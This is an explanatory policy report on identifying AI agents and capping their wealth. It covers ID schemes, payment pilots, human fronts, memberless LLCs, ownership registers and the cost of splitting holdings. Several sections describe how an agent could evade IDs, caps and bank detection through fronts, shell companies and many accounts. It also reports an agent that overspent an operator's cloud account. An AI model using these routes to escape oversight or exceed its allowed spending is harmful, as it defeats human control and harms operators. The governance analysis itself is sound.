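| How it ends | Services block the ID; the deployer can shut the instance down | The certifier withdraws the certificate | The permission expires or the user cancels it |

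The identifier in the 2024 scheme names the system and then the instance. It also links to the system's documentation, a record of past incidents, and the IDs of any instances that this one started or that started it. Chan and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an agent to make scam phone calls. The agent creates sub-agents at several AI companies to share the work. If the telephone company has required an ID from each sub-agent, police can follow the links back to the original agent and, through its deployer, to the user.

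Criminals would try to forge such IDs. They could alter one on its way to the service, invent one in a reputable company's name, or copy a genuine ID onto a different agent. Ordinary web encryption prevents alteration in transit, and a digital signature exposes an invented ID. Copying is harder to stop because the copied ID is genuine. To prevent it, the issuer has to bind the ID to each of the agent's outputs, much as some news photographs carry signed data about their origin.

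A deployer can create an ID whenever a user clicks "new chat". When an operator runs an agent's weights on a rented server, there is no deployer to create one, and Chan and colleagues leave the practical details to later work.

In 2025, Chan and colleagues separated the question of who is responsible for an agent from facts about the agent itself. To establish responsibility, somebody checks the identity of a person or company and links it to the agent. The name doesn't have to be public, because a trusted intermediary could hold it and release it for legal action, as internet providers can in a criminal investigation. Certificates cover facts about the agent, such as which tools it can use or how closely a person supervises it. These facts can change as the agent runs, so certifiers would have to renew or withdraw certificates regularly.

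Certifiers may also do their job badly. TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often made none of the checks it advertised. Edelman found in 2009 that websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without one. Dishonest websites have more to gain from a certificate, and the same might be true of agents with something to hide.

### Model, running copy or operator

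These schemes attach IDs to different things, and standards bodies have not settled which is right. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) reports on discussions at a San Francisco meeting of the IETF, which sets technical standards for the internet. It notes that the people who work on OAuth have not always been precise about whether an identifier refers to a piece of software or to one running copy of it.

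*A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) includes in the agent's ID a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the model's core parameters. This works poorly for open weights. All unaltered copies of GLM-5.2 have the same fingerprint, so a service that refused that fingerprint would refuse thousands of lawful users. Changing a single parameter produces a new fingerprint. A remote service also can't tell which weights produced a message unless secure hardware attests to them.

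An ID for each running copy of an agent is more precise, but the operator of a banned copy can start another in seconds. Links between parent and child copies help only if the operator leaves them in place. Chan and colleagues concede that a user could break a link by pasting the contents of an old session into a new one.

Standards groups mostly treat agents as workloads, meaning programs that an organisation runs, according to *AI Identity* (2026). The organisation gives each program a certificate with a name made up of the organisation's domain and a path. This suits a company that knows all its programs. To an outsider, a certificate from an unfamiliar domain shows only that whoever controls the domain vouches for the agent, and domain registrars often know very little about who that is.

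Newer proposals therefore also identify the agent's operator. *AI Identity* describes credentials that bind an agent to a person or organisation, and *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) contains a formal scheme for linking people's existing logins to their agents. A service that bans an operator can then refuse all of that operator's agents. This link is probably the most useful one for controlling agents that copy themselves, but an agent with no operator cannot honestly provide it.

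### A $200 permission, step by step

Suppose a user wants an agent to buy headphones for no more than $200 by Friday. Under the scheme of South and colleagues, the purchase would go roughly like this:

1. The user logs in to an identity provider, which issues a signed token with the user's identity.
2. The user registers the agent with the provider. The agent gets its own token, which contains an identifier and can describe what the agent is able to do.
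3. The user signs a permission for this agent to spend up to $200 until the end of Friday. The permission contains fingerprints of the other two tokens, so nobody can attach it to a different user or agent.
4. The agent finds headphones for $180 and presents all three tokens to the shop.
5. The shop verifies the signatures, checks the price and the date, and asks a web address named in the permission whether the user has cancelled it.
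6. The shop takes the payment and sends the user a receipt.

The receipt comes from a similar scheme in *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for the consultancy Public Digital. It lets the user see what the agent has done, stop it and challenge the purchase.

The $200 spending limit is harder to enforce than the deadline. If the agent buys a $180 item from each of two shops at the same moment, each shop sees a valid permission and a price under the limit, and the agent spends $360. Somebody has to keep a running total across shops, and the payment firm is the obvious candidate. If the agent copied itself along with its tokens, the shops couldn't tell the copies apart, but the shared total would still limit their combined spending to $200.

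Sub-agents raise the same difficulty. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension of the login standard that South and colleagues also build on, requires the service to check every step in a chain of delegation. No agent may pass on more authority than it has. Our shopper could therefore give a sub-agent a limit of $50 but not $300. But unless someone also adds up the spending, it could give five sub-agents a limit of $200 each.

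A cancelled permission stops working only when services learn of the cancellation. A shop that refreshes its list of cancelled permissions once an hour may keep selling to the agent for most of an hour after the user cancels. The shop could avoid this delay by checking with the provider before every sale, but the provider would then learn where the agent shops. A provider could instead issue permissions that last ten minutes and renew them automatically until the user objects.

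Turning a request into rules is the least certain step. A computer can enforce a $200 limit exactly, but whether headphones are "good" is a matter of taste. South and colleagues suggest that an AI system translate the user's words into fixed rules for the user to approve. They advise restricting the agent to particular resources, such as certain accounts, files or websites, because these limits hold even if someone tricks the agent. They also warn that people who receive too many approval requests start agreeing without reading them.

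### Know-your-agent projects in 2026

Payment firms have a practical reason to want agent IDs, because fraud software can flag purchases that are routine for an agent. Daly (2026), in *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud*, quotes a payments executive's example of a purchase at 3 a.m. from a cloud server, with none of the usual signs of a person using the website. The 2026 projects mostly aim to let approved agents through fraud checks.

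The most advanced example is a live pilot by Visa and two business-payment companies, BILL and Billtrust, in which agents pay invoices that the buyer has already approved. Billtrust recognises the agent through Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, and BILL completes the payment.

Kinexys, J.P. Morgan's blockchain unit, has finished the first phase of a test with the South Korean card company Hyundai Card. A Hyundai Card agent managed euros in a Frankfurt account and could ask to exchange currency. A Kinexys agent checked the Hyundai Card agent's identity and compared each request with a digitally signed mandate, then made the trade, refused it or passed it to a person. This is close to the headphones example, except that the two companies already knew each other. Daly thinks both projects are far from letting agents choose suppliers and negotiate terms by themselves.

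Ant International, Mastercard and Visa announced on 6 September that they had begun work on a framework for recognising trusted agents across card networks, digital wallets and marketplaces (Gordon, 2026, *'Know your agent'*). They are working through an industry platform that Singapore's central bank convened. Without a shared framework, an agent that Visa had approved might have to register again with every wallet and marketplace.

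In August, Hong Kong's financial regulators chose 36 projects from nearly 100 proposals for a supervised testing programme, according to HKMA's *First cohort of GenA.I. Sandbox++*. One of them, the telecoms company HKT's "Agentic ID", would bind each agent to a verified person or business and use zero-knowledge proofs to protect users' data. LiveNews.co.nz's *HKT to participate in GenA.I. Sandbox++ to develop AI Agent identity verification* (2026) describes plans for a trial and reports no results. Visa and Bank of China (Hong Kong) have completed a separate trial in which an agent made real purchases. The user had to consent at every step, according to Fintech Hong Kong's *Visa Completes AI Agent Payments Trial With BOCHK in Hong Kong*, so the trial provides little evidence about agents that work unsupervised.

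All these tests involve companies that want their agents to be recognised. They were not designed to show what happens when an agent presents no ID.

#### Signed web traffic

Loosemore notes that some agents that run in cloud browsers already sign their requests to websites. The company running the agent signs details of each request, such as the website's name and the time, and the website checks the signature against the company's public key. Visa's protocol uses this kind of signature.

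A signature on its own identifies whoever holds the key, but doesn't show which user sent the agent or what that user allowed. Someone running an open-weight agent at home could also publish a key, and a website could then recognise the agent when it came back and ban it if it misbehaved. But new keys are easy to make, so the website would have to give unfamiliar keys very few privileges until they had built up a record.

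NIST, the American standards institute, published a concept paper in February 2026 about applying existing identity and permission standards to agents. The Stop Rogue AI Act would require NIST to set standards for tracking agents.

#### Compulsory IDs

The EU's AI Act requires companies to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system. This is much weaker than requiring the system to carry an ID, since a chatbot can say it is AI without revealing which system it is or who runs it.

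Hong Kong's banking regulator, the HKMA, asked the industry in a November consultation on banks' use of agents whether to create a central register of trusted agents and "know your agent" standards, according to 金融界's *香港金管局公布四项金融科技措施 涵盖AI代理及跨境支付等* (2026). In the United States, Senator Warner's bill would create a federal registry of trusted agents.

A legislature could make either an agent's operator or the services the agent uses responsible for the agent's ID. If an agent has no operator, there is nobody to fine for leaving out the ID, so a duty on operators could not be enforced for that agent. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments require certain important services, such as banks that handle large transactions by AI systems, to obtain agents' IDs. Regulators can inspect a bank even if they cannot find the agent's operator.

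### Agents without an ID

The operator of an open-weight agent can leave out the software that presents an ID, and so can the agent if it controls its own code. The agent may then reach a website as unidentified software or through a person's browser. If it uses the browser, the website may receive the same cookies, account details and device signals as it would from the person. Loosemore accepts that bot-detection software will sometimes detect the agent, but not reliably. The software also can't establish whether the person asked the agent to act.

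Convenience might persuade some agents to identify themselves. In 2025, Chan and colleagues proposed agent channels, separate entrances to a website with simpler pages or higher usage limits. A service could require IDs there and close the channel in an emergency without shutting out people. The researchers hoped agents would choose these channels because agents struggled with pages designed for humans, but warned that this advantage might not last. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so websites may now have to make the human entrance less attractive to agents, for example by limiting how many requests each visitor can make.

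Browser sessions mainly help an agent with a willing operator, who can log in for it. An agent with no operator needs a session that its former owner left open, a stolen session, or accounts of its own. Refusing unidentified software would therefore hinder it more than an agent with an operator.

#### Limiting the action

Loosemore recommends that services check any evidence an agent provides about who is acting, and limit the action itself when they can't tell. For important actions, a service could cap spending, ask the account holder to confirm, issue a receipt and offer a way to undo the result. He would treat a logged-in session as evidence that someone controls the account, but not as proof that a person clicked the button.

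This protects customers well. If an attacker hijacks a shopping agent and tries to buy a $3,000 laptop, the request for confirmation goes to the customer's phone and the customer refuses. Loosemore is mostly concerned with agents that act for consumers, and his approach seems right for those agents.

Confirmation messages and reversible transactions are less effective against an agent that nobody wants to supervise. If the agent opened the account itself, the confirmation message goes to its own inbox. A willing operator will confirm whatever the agent asks for. A laptop can be returned to the shop if the transaction is undone, but a compute provider cannot recover a week of computing that the agent has already used.

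Caps and delays still work in these cases because they don't depend on anyone's answer. A freelance site could limit every new account to five bids a day and hold its first payment for two weeks. A person with a day job might hardly notice, while an agent that has to pay for a server every day could run out of money. However, people who need the money just as urgently would also have to wait.

#### Refusing by default

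A service could go further and refuse any software without an acceptable ID. In 2024, Chan and colleagues instead favoured limited experiments and thought services should still admit AI systems without IDs, perhaps with tighter limits on use.

They compare IDs with HTTPS, the encryption that protects web pages. HTTPS became normal without a central authority enforcing it, partly because browsers warned people about websites that lacked it. But a browser can always detect a missing HTTPS certificate, whereas a website often can't tell an agent without an ID from a person, who wouldn't have one either.

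Refusing agents by default therefore requires either a good way to tell agents from people or a rule that people must prove they are human. Suppose a shop has 100,000 human visitors a day and its software mistakes 1 per cent of them for agents. It would turn away 1,000 people a day, which few shops would accept for long. A shop could instead run the check only at payment, which fewer visitors reach and where they expect some questions.

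Ordinary programs also make an ID requirement hard to enforce. Search engines, price-comparison sites and backup tools visit websites all the time, and Chan and colleagues doubt that an ID system could extend to all traditional software. If a service exempts such programs, an agent can imitate one. Refusing visitors without an ID is much easier for a service that deals only with agents, or that has a separate channel for them.

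Issuers also have to check applicants properly, or an agent with no operator could obtain an ID. And enough services have to take part that the agent can't easily go elsewhere, though the share needed may be smaller than expected. In the growth model, an agent stops multiplying when it loses about 12 per cent of its income. If services that provide 30 per cent of its income refuse unidentified software and recognise the agent 40 per cent of the time, it loses 12 per cent, assuming that it can't replace the lost work.

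#### People who want to stay anonymous

Mistakes would probably most affect people whose web traffic already looks unusual, such as those who block cookies or share an internet address through a privacy service. Some people also depend on agents. Flanagan gives the example of someone who needs help navigating websites because of a disability.

For people who do use an ID, the main risk is that companies link their activities. An agent's instructions can reveal more than ordinary browsing. Flanagan imagines a person whose agent books a flight that accommodates a medical condition, stays under a certain price and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. The airline doesn't need to know all of that, but several companies that see the same identifier could piece it together. Chan and colleagues add that less anonymity could discourage whistleblowers.

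Better design can reduce these drawbacks. An identity provider can give each service a different pseudonym for the same user, as with personhood credentials. Flanagan also points out that a service can confirm an agent's authority without always learning who granted it. The headphones shop needs to know that someone has authorised $180 and that the payment will go through, but the payment firm could withhold that person's name.

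Public services have less freedom to turn people away. Loosemore cites a Dutch municipality where objections to property-tax valuations rose by 400 per cent after a company launched an AI service for filing them. The people behind these objections had a right to object, and some might not have managed it alone. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) warn in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* that measures against surges in demand could make access less equal. An office could require an ID for each objection, but it would still have to read all the valid ones.

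#### The power of issuers

If many services refuse agents without IDs, the companies that issue them gain considerable power. South and colleagues point out that an identity provider such as Google or Facebook could follow an agent from service to service and build a detailed profile of its user. A provider could also refuse to register agents that compete with its own, or lock out an operator by mistake. Chan and colleagues recognise the danger that a user with an open-weight model might have to go back to a large AI company just to get an acceptable ID.

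Websites have commercial reasons to refuse agents. Flanagan observes that agents which compare prices and pay without looking at advertisements challenge some business models. A shop could turn such agents away and describe this as a security measure.

Chan and colleagues suggest a service modelled on Let's Encrypt, which automatically issues security certificates to websites. This would let people who run their own agents obtain IDs without depending on a large company. But Let's Encrypt checks only that the applicant controls the website, and an agent with no operator could pass a similar test. Adding identity checks would exclude such agents, but would also bring back the cost and loss of privacy. Having several issuers would give a wrongly refused user somewhere else to apply. Services would then have to decide which issuers to trust, because an agent could get its ID from the least careful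 issuer they accept.

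## Limits on what an agent can hold when a person or company fronts for it

Agent IDs and identity checks show who is behind an agent but not what the agent is trying to do, so they don't stop a front or a willing operator. A provider with no grounds to refuse such a customer can still limit how much the customer's agent holds or spends.

### People who front for an agent

An agent could deceive someone into fronting for it, for example by posing as a foreign company that needs a person to collect payments in the United States. The front has a real passport and face, so they pass document checks, live face checks and repeat checks. They are more likely to fail when the bank asks where the money comes from, because they can only repeat what the agent told them.

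In the United States, fraud and money laundering generally require that a person acted knowingly, so a front who honestly believed the story usually has a defence. That defence may fail if they deliberately avoided learning the truth. Courts call this wilful blindness and can treat it as knowledge, according to Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), a law firm's guide to the legal risks of AI agents. Even an innocent front may have to repay the bank if a buyer disputes a payment after the agent has spent the money.

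A paid front knows about the arrangement, so they can rehearse an explanation for the payments and join a monthly video call. They also take a bigger legal risk. Lying to a bank about who will use an account can be a crime even if the agent earns its money lawfully. American courts have sentenced people who lent their names to North Korean workers.

Both kinds of front can also keep the agent's money. An agent isn't a legal person, so it cannot sue for the balance of an account in someone else's name, and the front's creditors may also be able to claim that balance. A front who earns $3,450 for lending their name might resist stealing $2,000 but not $200,000. A rich agent therefore has a reason to spread its money over many fronts even without a legal cap.

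An operator who willingly fronts for an agent can answer the bank's questions truthfully, but owes the agent's bills. A recent California law generally stops people who develop, modify or use an AI system from escaping civil liability solely because the system acted autonomously.

Criminal liability is less certain. Alston & Bird's lawyers consider an agent that breaks into another company's computers. If the operator ordered the break-in, a court would probably treat the agent as a tool. If the operator gave only a vague instruction, the outcome may depend on how foreseeable the break-in was and whether the operator avoided asking how the agent worked. If nobody could reasonably have expected the break-in, prosecutors would struggle to prove intent. An operator who gives a capable agent some money and tells it to earn more probably falls into the second category, and no criminal court had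 decided a case of that kind by July 2026.

A platform can strengthen its legal case by telling the operator to keep the agent out. Amazon sued Perplexity, whose AI browser shopped in customers' password-protected accounts with the customers' permission. A court found that Amazon would probably win some of its claims, largely because Amazon said the visits had continued after it withdrew its own permission. The court's order against Perplexity is on hold during an appeal.

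### Companies with no people in them

A front can also be a company. An American limited liability company (LLC) can own property and sign contracts, and its owners, called members, generally don't have to pay its debts. The law professor Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, argues that existing law already lets software control such a company with no human members. His method has four steps:

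1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The LLC adopts an operating agreement, its private rulebook, which commits it to do whatever the software decides.
3. The person transfers the software and any machines it runs on to the LLC.
4. The person leaves, and the LLC has no members.

The software gains no rights, but its decisions now count legally as the company's. Matthew Scherer, the main critic of this reading, argues that a company without members stops being an LLC, because New York's statute defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons". Bayern replies that a definition doesn't override a statute's working rules, and that the same statute lets an LLC continue in some situations after losing its last member. Those provisions show that an LLC can lack members for a while, but less clearly that it can lack them for ever.

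Bayern's argument still works if an LLC must have a member. Two LLCs could own each other, so that each has a member. A founder could pay 1,000 strangers a small sum to become members, and require 990 of them to agree before anyone can change the rules. A founder could also write a false name on the form. Only one state has to tolerate such a company, because other states normally leave a company's internal affairs to the state that created it.

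LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, accepts that the method works but considers it dangerous. LoPucki argues that software-run companies would do best in crime, because nobody can arrest them, and that a company's name would hide from its trading partners that they were dealing with software. LoPucki doubts that any government could stop this, since states compete for company fees and a company can easily move to a more lenient state.

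Some states have moved towards allowing such companies. In Cambridge University Press' *A Q&A with Shawn Bayern, author of Autonomous Organizations* (2021), Bayern describes new statutes in Vermont and Wyoming as almost "safe harbors" for his techniques. Government Technology reports that Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, thought an agent probably could not start an LLC there because of the "human touches" in the state's rules. Bayern's method avoids this obstacle because a person starts the company and then leaves.

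Banks are probably a bigger obstacle than company law. They can ask who controls a company, and a memberless LLC run by an agent could not truthfully name a person. The company could hold Bitcoin instead, or the founder could stay on as a figurehead, but with a figurehead the agent would still be relying on a human front, with the added paperwork of a company.

### Registers of owners

Police can sometimes look up the person behind a company in a register of beneficial owners. The US Corporate Transparency Act was meant to create one by making most small companies report their owners to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crime unit, but in March 2025 FinCEN exempted American companies. In August 2026 the Treasury announced that the exemption was permanent and that FinCEN would delete what Americans had already reported (U.S. Department of the Treasury, *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership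 Reporting Requirements*, 2026). Foreign companies registered to do business in the United States must still report their foreign owners.

The Treasury called the old requirement a burden on millions of law-abiding business owners, which is fair, since very few of them front for anybody. The Act remains law, however, and *FinCEN Finalizes Changes to the Corporate Transparency Act* (2026), from the law firm Butler Snow, suggests that the exemption may not settle the matter for American companies.

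State records often don't show who owns an LLC, because many states let one form without disclosing its owners (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, *How to Count AIs*, 2026). Delaware's form asks for a registered office and a registered agent, who accepts legal papers for the company. To find the owners, an investigator would have to start with that agent or the company's bank.

Britain publishes the names of people who own more than 25 per cent of a company, and European Union countries keep registers that the authorities can search. These records help when the owner is real, but as with the 2024 cloud proposal, ownership can be split among people who each fall below the threshold, as Bayern's 1,000 paid members all would.

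### What to attach a cap to

A cap can apply to each account, each agent or each controlling person.

| Cap on | What a provider must know | How an agent gets round it |
|---|---|---|
| Each account | The account's balance | It opens more accounts |
| Each agent | Which accounts agents use, and where one agent ends and another begins | It makes copies or passes money to other agents |
| Each controlling person | Every account that person controls, at every firm | It uses fronts |

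A cap on each account is the easiest limit to run, because a bank can enforce it without consulting anyone else. Denton's value limits on agents' wallets are an example.

A cap on each agent, though it sounds fairer, requires someone to count agents. Arbel and colleagues imagine a user in 2030 who asks an agent to fix a slow internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, which bring in other companies' agents. The original and its copies could count as one agent or eighteen, so under a limit of $1,000 per agent they could hold $1,000 or $18,000. Counting is also hard because some of these agents exist for only a few minutes, and a long-lived agent may replace its model, instructions and memory piece by piece until nothing of the original is left.

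A cap on each controlling person avoids this. The US futures regulator already limits how many contracts a trader may hold in certain commodities, counting all accounts that the trader controls or owns at least 10 per cent of. Futures trade on a small number of exchanges, and brokers report large positions to the regulator. A cap would be harder to enforce on agents, because they can keep money at thousands of firms, most of which report nothing about ordinary customers.

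A limit on holdings does not limit turnover. An account that may never contain more than $1,000 can still take in and pay out $600 a day, or $219,000 a year. An agent can also stay below the limit by paying for a server months in advance. A useful cap would have to cover spending too, and count prepaid services as holdings.

### The price of splitting

Suppose each identity may hold *K* dollars and costs *i* dollars to obtain. An agent that wants to hold *W* dollars needs *W*/*K* identities, so the cost of getting round the cap is

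$$\text{cost} = \frac{iW}{K}$$

If each identity costs $20 and can hold at most $1,000, an agent needs 1,000 identities to hold $1 million, at a total cost of $20,000. That is 2 per cent of the sum, roughly what an ordinary shop pays in card fees. The percentage is always the price of an identity divided by the cap (*i*/*K*), however much the agent wants to hold.

A cap therefore restricts a determined agent only if identities are expensive compared with the amount each may hold. If every identity required a front paid $3,450, the least that one of the North Korean workers' American helpers earned, splitting a million dollars into $1,000 holdings would cost $3.45 million. If each front could hold $100,000, the cost would fall to 3.45 per cent of the money. Lowering the cap to $100 would make even $20 identities cost a fifth of the money, but an honest operator could then not rent a server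 that costs $480 a day.

In the growth model, starting a new copy of an agent costs $1,000, so most copies would not need to hide a million dollars. If each identity could hold only $500, a copy would need two identities to save enough to start another. Adding $40 to the cost of a copy would lower growth from 7 to about 6.5 per cent a day.

The calculation changes if investigators can connect the accounts. Suppose each of the 1,000 accounts has a 0.1 per cent chance of attracting an investigation in a given year. If each investigation stops at one account, the agent can expect to lose about $1,000 a year. If any investigation leads to all the others, the chance of losing the whole million is

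$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%$$

The agent could keep its accounts in separate groups to limit the damage, but each group would need its own devices, addresses and helpers, which would make every identity more expensive.

### How banks look for common control

Banks look for accounts that share details, such as a phone number, postal address, device or photograph on an identity document, and for accounts that behave alike. Twenty accounts opened in the same week that log in one after another and pay the same recipient are probably connected. Software groups matching accounts into clusters, and staff investigate the most unusual ones. Staff have to be careful because students in one building share an internet connection and families share laptops.

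An agent could give each account its own phone number and virtual computer, but the payments are harder to disguise. To buy something for $20,000 with accounts capped at $1,000, it has to pay one seller from twenty accounts or move money between accounts first, and either looks odd. Copies of an agent that each rent a separate server for $480 a day don't have to pool money. A cap would therefore hinder an agent that wants one expensive thing more than it would hinder a growing number of copies that each spend little.

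Each bank sees only its own part of the cluster, so if a thousand accounts are spread evenly over a hundred banks, each bank sees ten. American law lets banks voluntarily share suspicions of money laundering, but an agent with lawful customers may give them nothing to suspect, and the law mostly doesn't cover compute providers and freelance sites. Privacy and bank-secrecy laws restrict sharing between countries, and people have no international identification number that firms could use to match accounts.

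Better privacy would make it even harder to add up a customer's total across firms. With personhood credentials, ten firms could each enforce a cap perfectly and still be unable to tell that they had the same customer. Enforcing a total would require either a way to combine the firms' figures without revealing names or a central register of everyone's accounts.

### A cloud bill with no limit on it

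Many operators have no spending limit, even when they would want one. On 9 May 2026 an agent asked to join DN42, a hobbyist network where people practise running internet infrastructure. It said its user wanted an index of the network and had given it a key to Amazon's cloud that expired the following week. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) describes the incident from the perspective of the network's members.

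The agent had full access to the operator's cloud account. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026), the agent chose five machines with 48 virtual processors each, along with other services, then ran its set-up instructions repeatedly, duplicating everything. The operator noticed a day later, when Amazon charged their card $6,531.30. Commenters estimated that a server costing $5 a month could have done the scanning.

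The operator seems to have left no full account of the episode, only messages in the network's chat. A Hacker News commenter quotes one in which the operator asks for a refund because "the mistake was from AI agent not from Human". Amazon negotiated the bill down to $1,894, so the operator still paid for machines that the agent had picked. According to the logs, the operator decided to use a better agent next time.

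Amazon offers budget controls, but its billing data can arrive up to 24 hours late, so a budget limit may take effect only after the money is spent. InfoQ describes a second case, in which thieves stole access keys from a three-person agency that normally paid $10 to $15 a month and ran up $14,000 in a day on Anthropic's Claude models. A default limit of ten times the agency's usual monthly bill would have stopped the thieves at about $150, if Amazon had measured the spending as it happened.

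Limits on servers work faster than limits on spending. Amazon records a server launch within minutes, and a customer can block an agent in advance from launching large servers. Prepayment, as on Akash, is simpler still because the agent can't run up a debt. These measures help operators who want their agent to stop, but an operator willing to let it continue can raise the limit or add money.

### Whether the law caps what an agent may accumulate

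No law in the United States, Britain or the European Union appears to limit how much money or computing power a lawful, registered agent may accumulate. Banking and sanctions rules restrict whose money a firm may handle but do not cap how much of it software may manage.

Delaware has the most detailed plan for registered agents. A draft bill of 2 June, the Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would create the artificial intelligence company (AIC), a company managed by an AI agent. A committee would admit companies to a supervised trial, each for up to 24 months. Several provisions close the gaps that Bayern describes. An AIC has exactly one member, dissolves if it loses that member, and may not own another AIC. The member must be able to shut the agent down, and the company's public filing names the member. However, the member can be an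 ordinary Delaware company, so the committee would still have to ask who was behind it.

The bill sets a minimum for an AIC's capital, which protects people who trade with a poor AIC, but no maximum. Delaware's Secretary of State would fix the minimum, and the member would have to top up any shortfall. A member who did so would generally not owe the AIC's debts, except after fraud, a wilful violation of law, or business outside the company's stated purpose that the member knew or should have known about. Each AIC would also pay $1,000 a year in tax, so splitting a fortune among a thousand of them would cost $1 million a year. If Delaware capped each company's holdings at $100,000, an operator who split a fortune among companies at the cap would pay 1 per cent of it each year in this tax alone.

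The bill is not law. Jenkins (2026), in *Alternative Entities*, relays a report that legislators will probably introduce it in 2027, and asks why anyone would want to shield such a company's owners from liability.

Arbel and colleagues go further and propose eventually making registration compulsory. An agent that deals with the public would have to act through an "A-corp", a company that AI systems run and identifiable humans own. A public register would list each company's owners and cryptographic keys, along with what each of its agents may do, such as commit up to $10,000 before a certain date. Businesses would have to check the register before dealing with an agent, and could share liability if they didn't. The researchers doubt voluntary registration would be enough, because some sellers prefer not to know who their customers are.

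These limits restrict what one agent may agree to, but they don't cap what the company may own. To cap wealth, legislators would also have to define which assets count, combine the holdings of all the companies that one person controls, and decide what happens to any surplus. If the surplus goes to the owner, a willing operator can accept it and promptly lend it back, so the operator's own contributions would have to count toward the cap too. If an agent has no operator, there is nobody to receive the surplus, and a court might have to take charge of it.

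### The argument over a legal cap

The main reason for a legal cap is that, without one, operators can gain by giving up control of their agents. Suppose two people each run one agent on a $480 server. The first reviews and rejects every expansion, while the second lets the agent reinvest all its profits. At 7 per cent a day, the second has seven or eight copies after a month and can undercut the first, who then has to loosen control or lose customers. If the law allowed each of them two servers, the second operator could gain only one server by giving up control. A cap would also limit how much an agent could do before anyone noticed a mistake, as a working limit would have done for the DN42 operator.

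A flat cap on an agent's holdings would restrict the wrong agents. A hospital's purchasing agent might handle millions of dollars a month under close supervision. Spore.fun's surviving agent, one of the richest self-funding agents on record, had $114,072. A $1 million limit would therefore restrict the hospital's agent but would not affect Spore.fun's, or any number of copies holding $1,000 each.

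It is also hard to define which agents the limits should cover. A law that counted all automated payments would cover much of the economy, including company treasury software that may move money all day within rules a person set. If the law instead exempted anything with human approval, an operator could easily escape it by clicking "approve" once a week, which would make the agent a mere assistant on paper.

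Opponents also expect agents to move. In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) argue that without a lawful way to operate in the United States, autonomous businesses will go offshore and use anonymous infrastructure that no court can reach. Both have a stake in this argument, since Patibanda-Sanchez would help to run the programme and Nay founded the firm building it (The Next Web, *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity*). But Bayern and LoPucki, who have no such stake and disagree about how dangerous these businesses are, both think that agents need only one permissive jurisdiction.

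A company that moves abroad still has customers at home, so a country with a cap could refuse to recognise companies from countries without one and punish local businesses that deal with them. Arbel and colleagues expect sellers of computing power to prefer registered agents in any case, because the law would protect those contracts. That seems right for large hosts that bill monthly, but a host that takes cryptocurrency in advance has little reason to care whether it can sue.

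A limit that rises with the operator's accountability would answer the hospital's objection better than a flat cap. An agent might start with a default limit of $10,000, which its operator could raise by proving who they are, setting aside capital and showing that they can shut the agent down, much as Delaware's bill requires. Operators could still get around the limit by splitting money across many identities. At $20 per identity, this would cost only 0.2 per cent of the money, so the default would have to be much lower or identities much more expensive.
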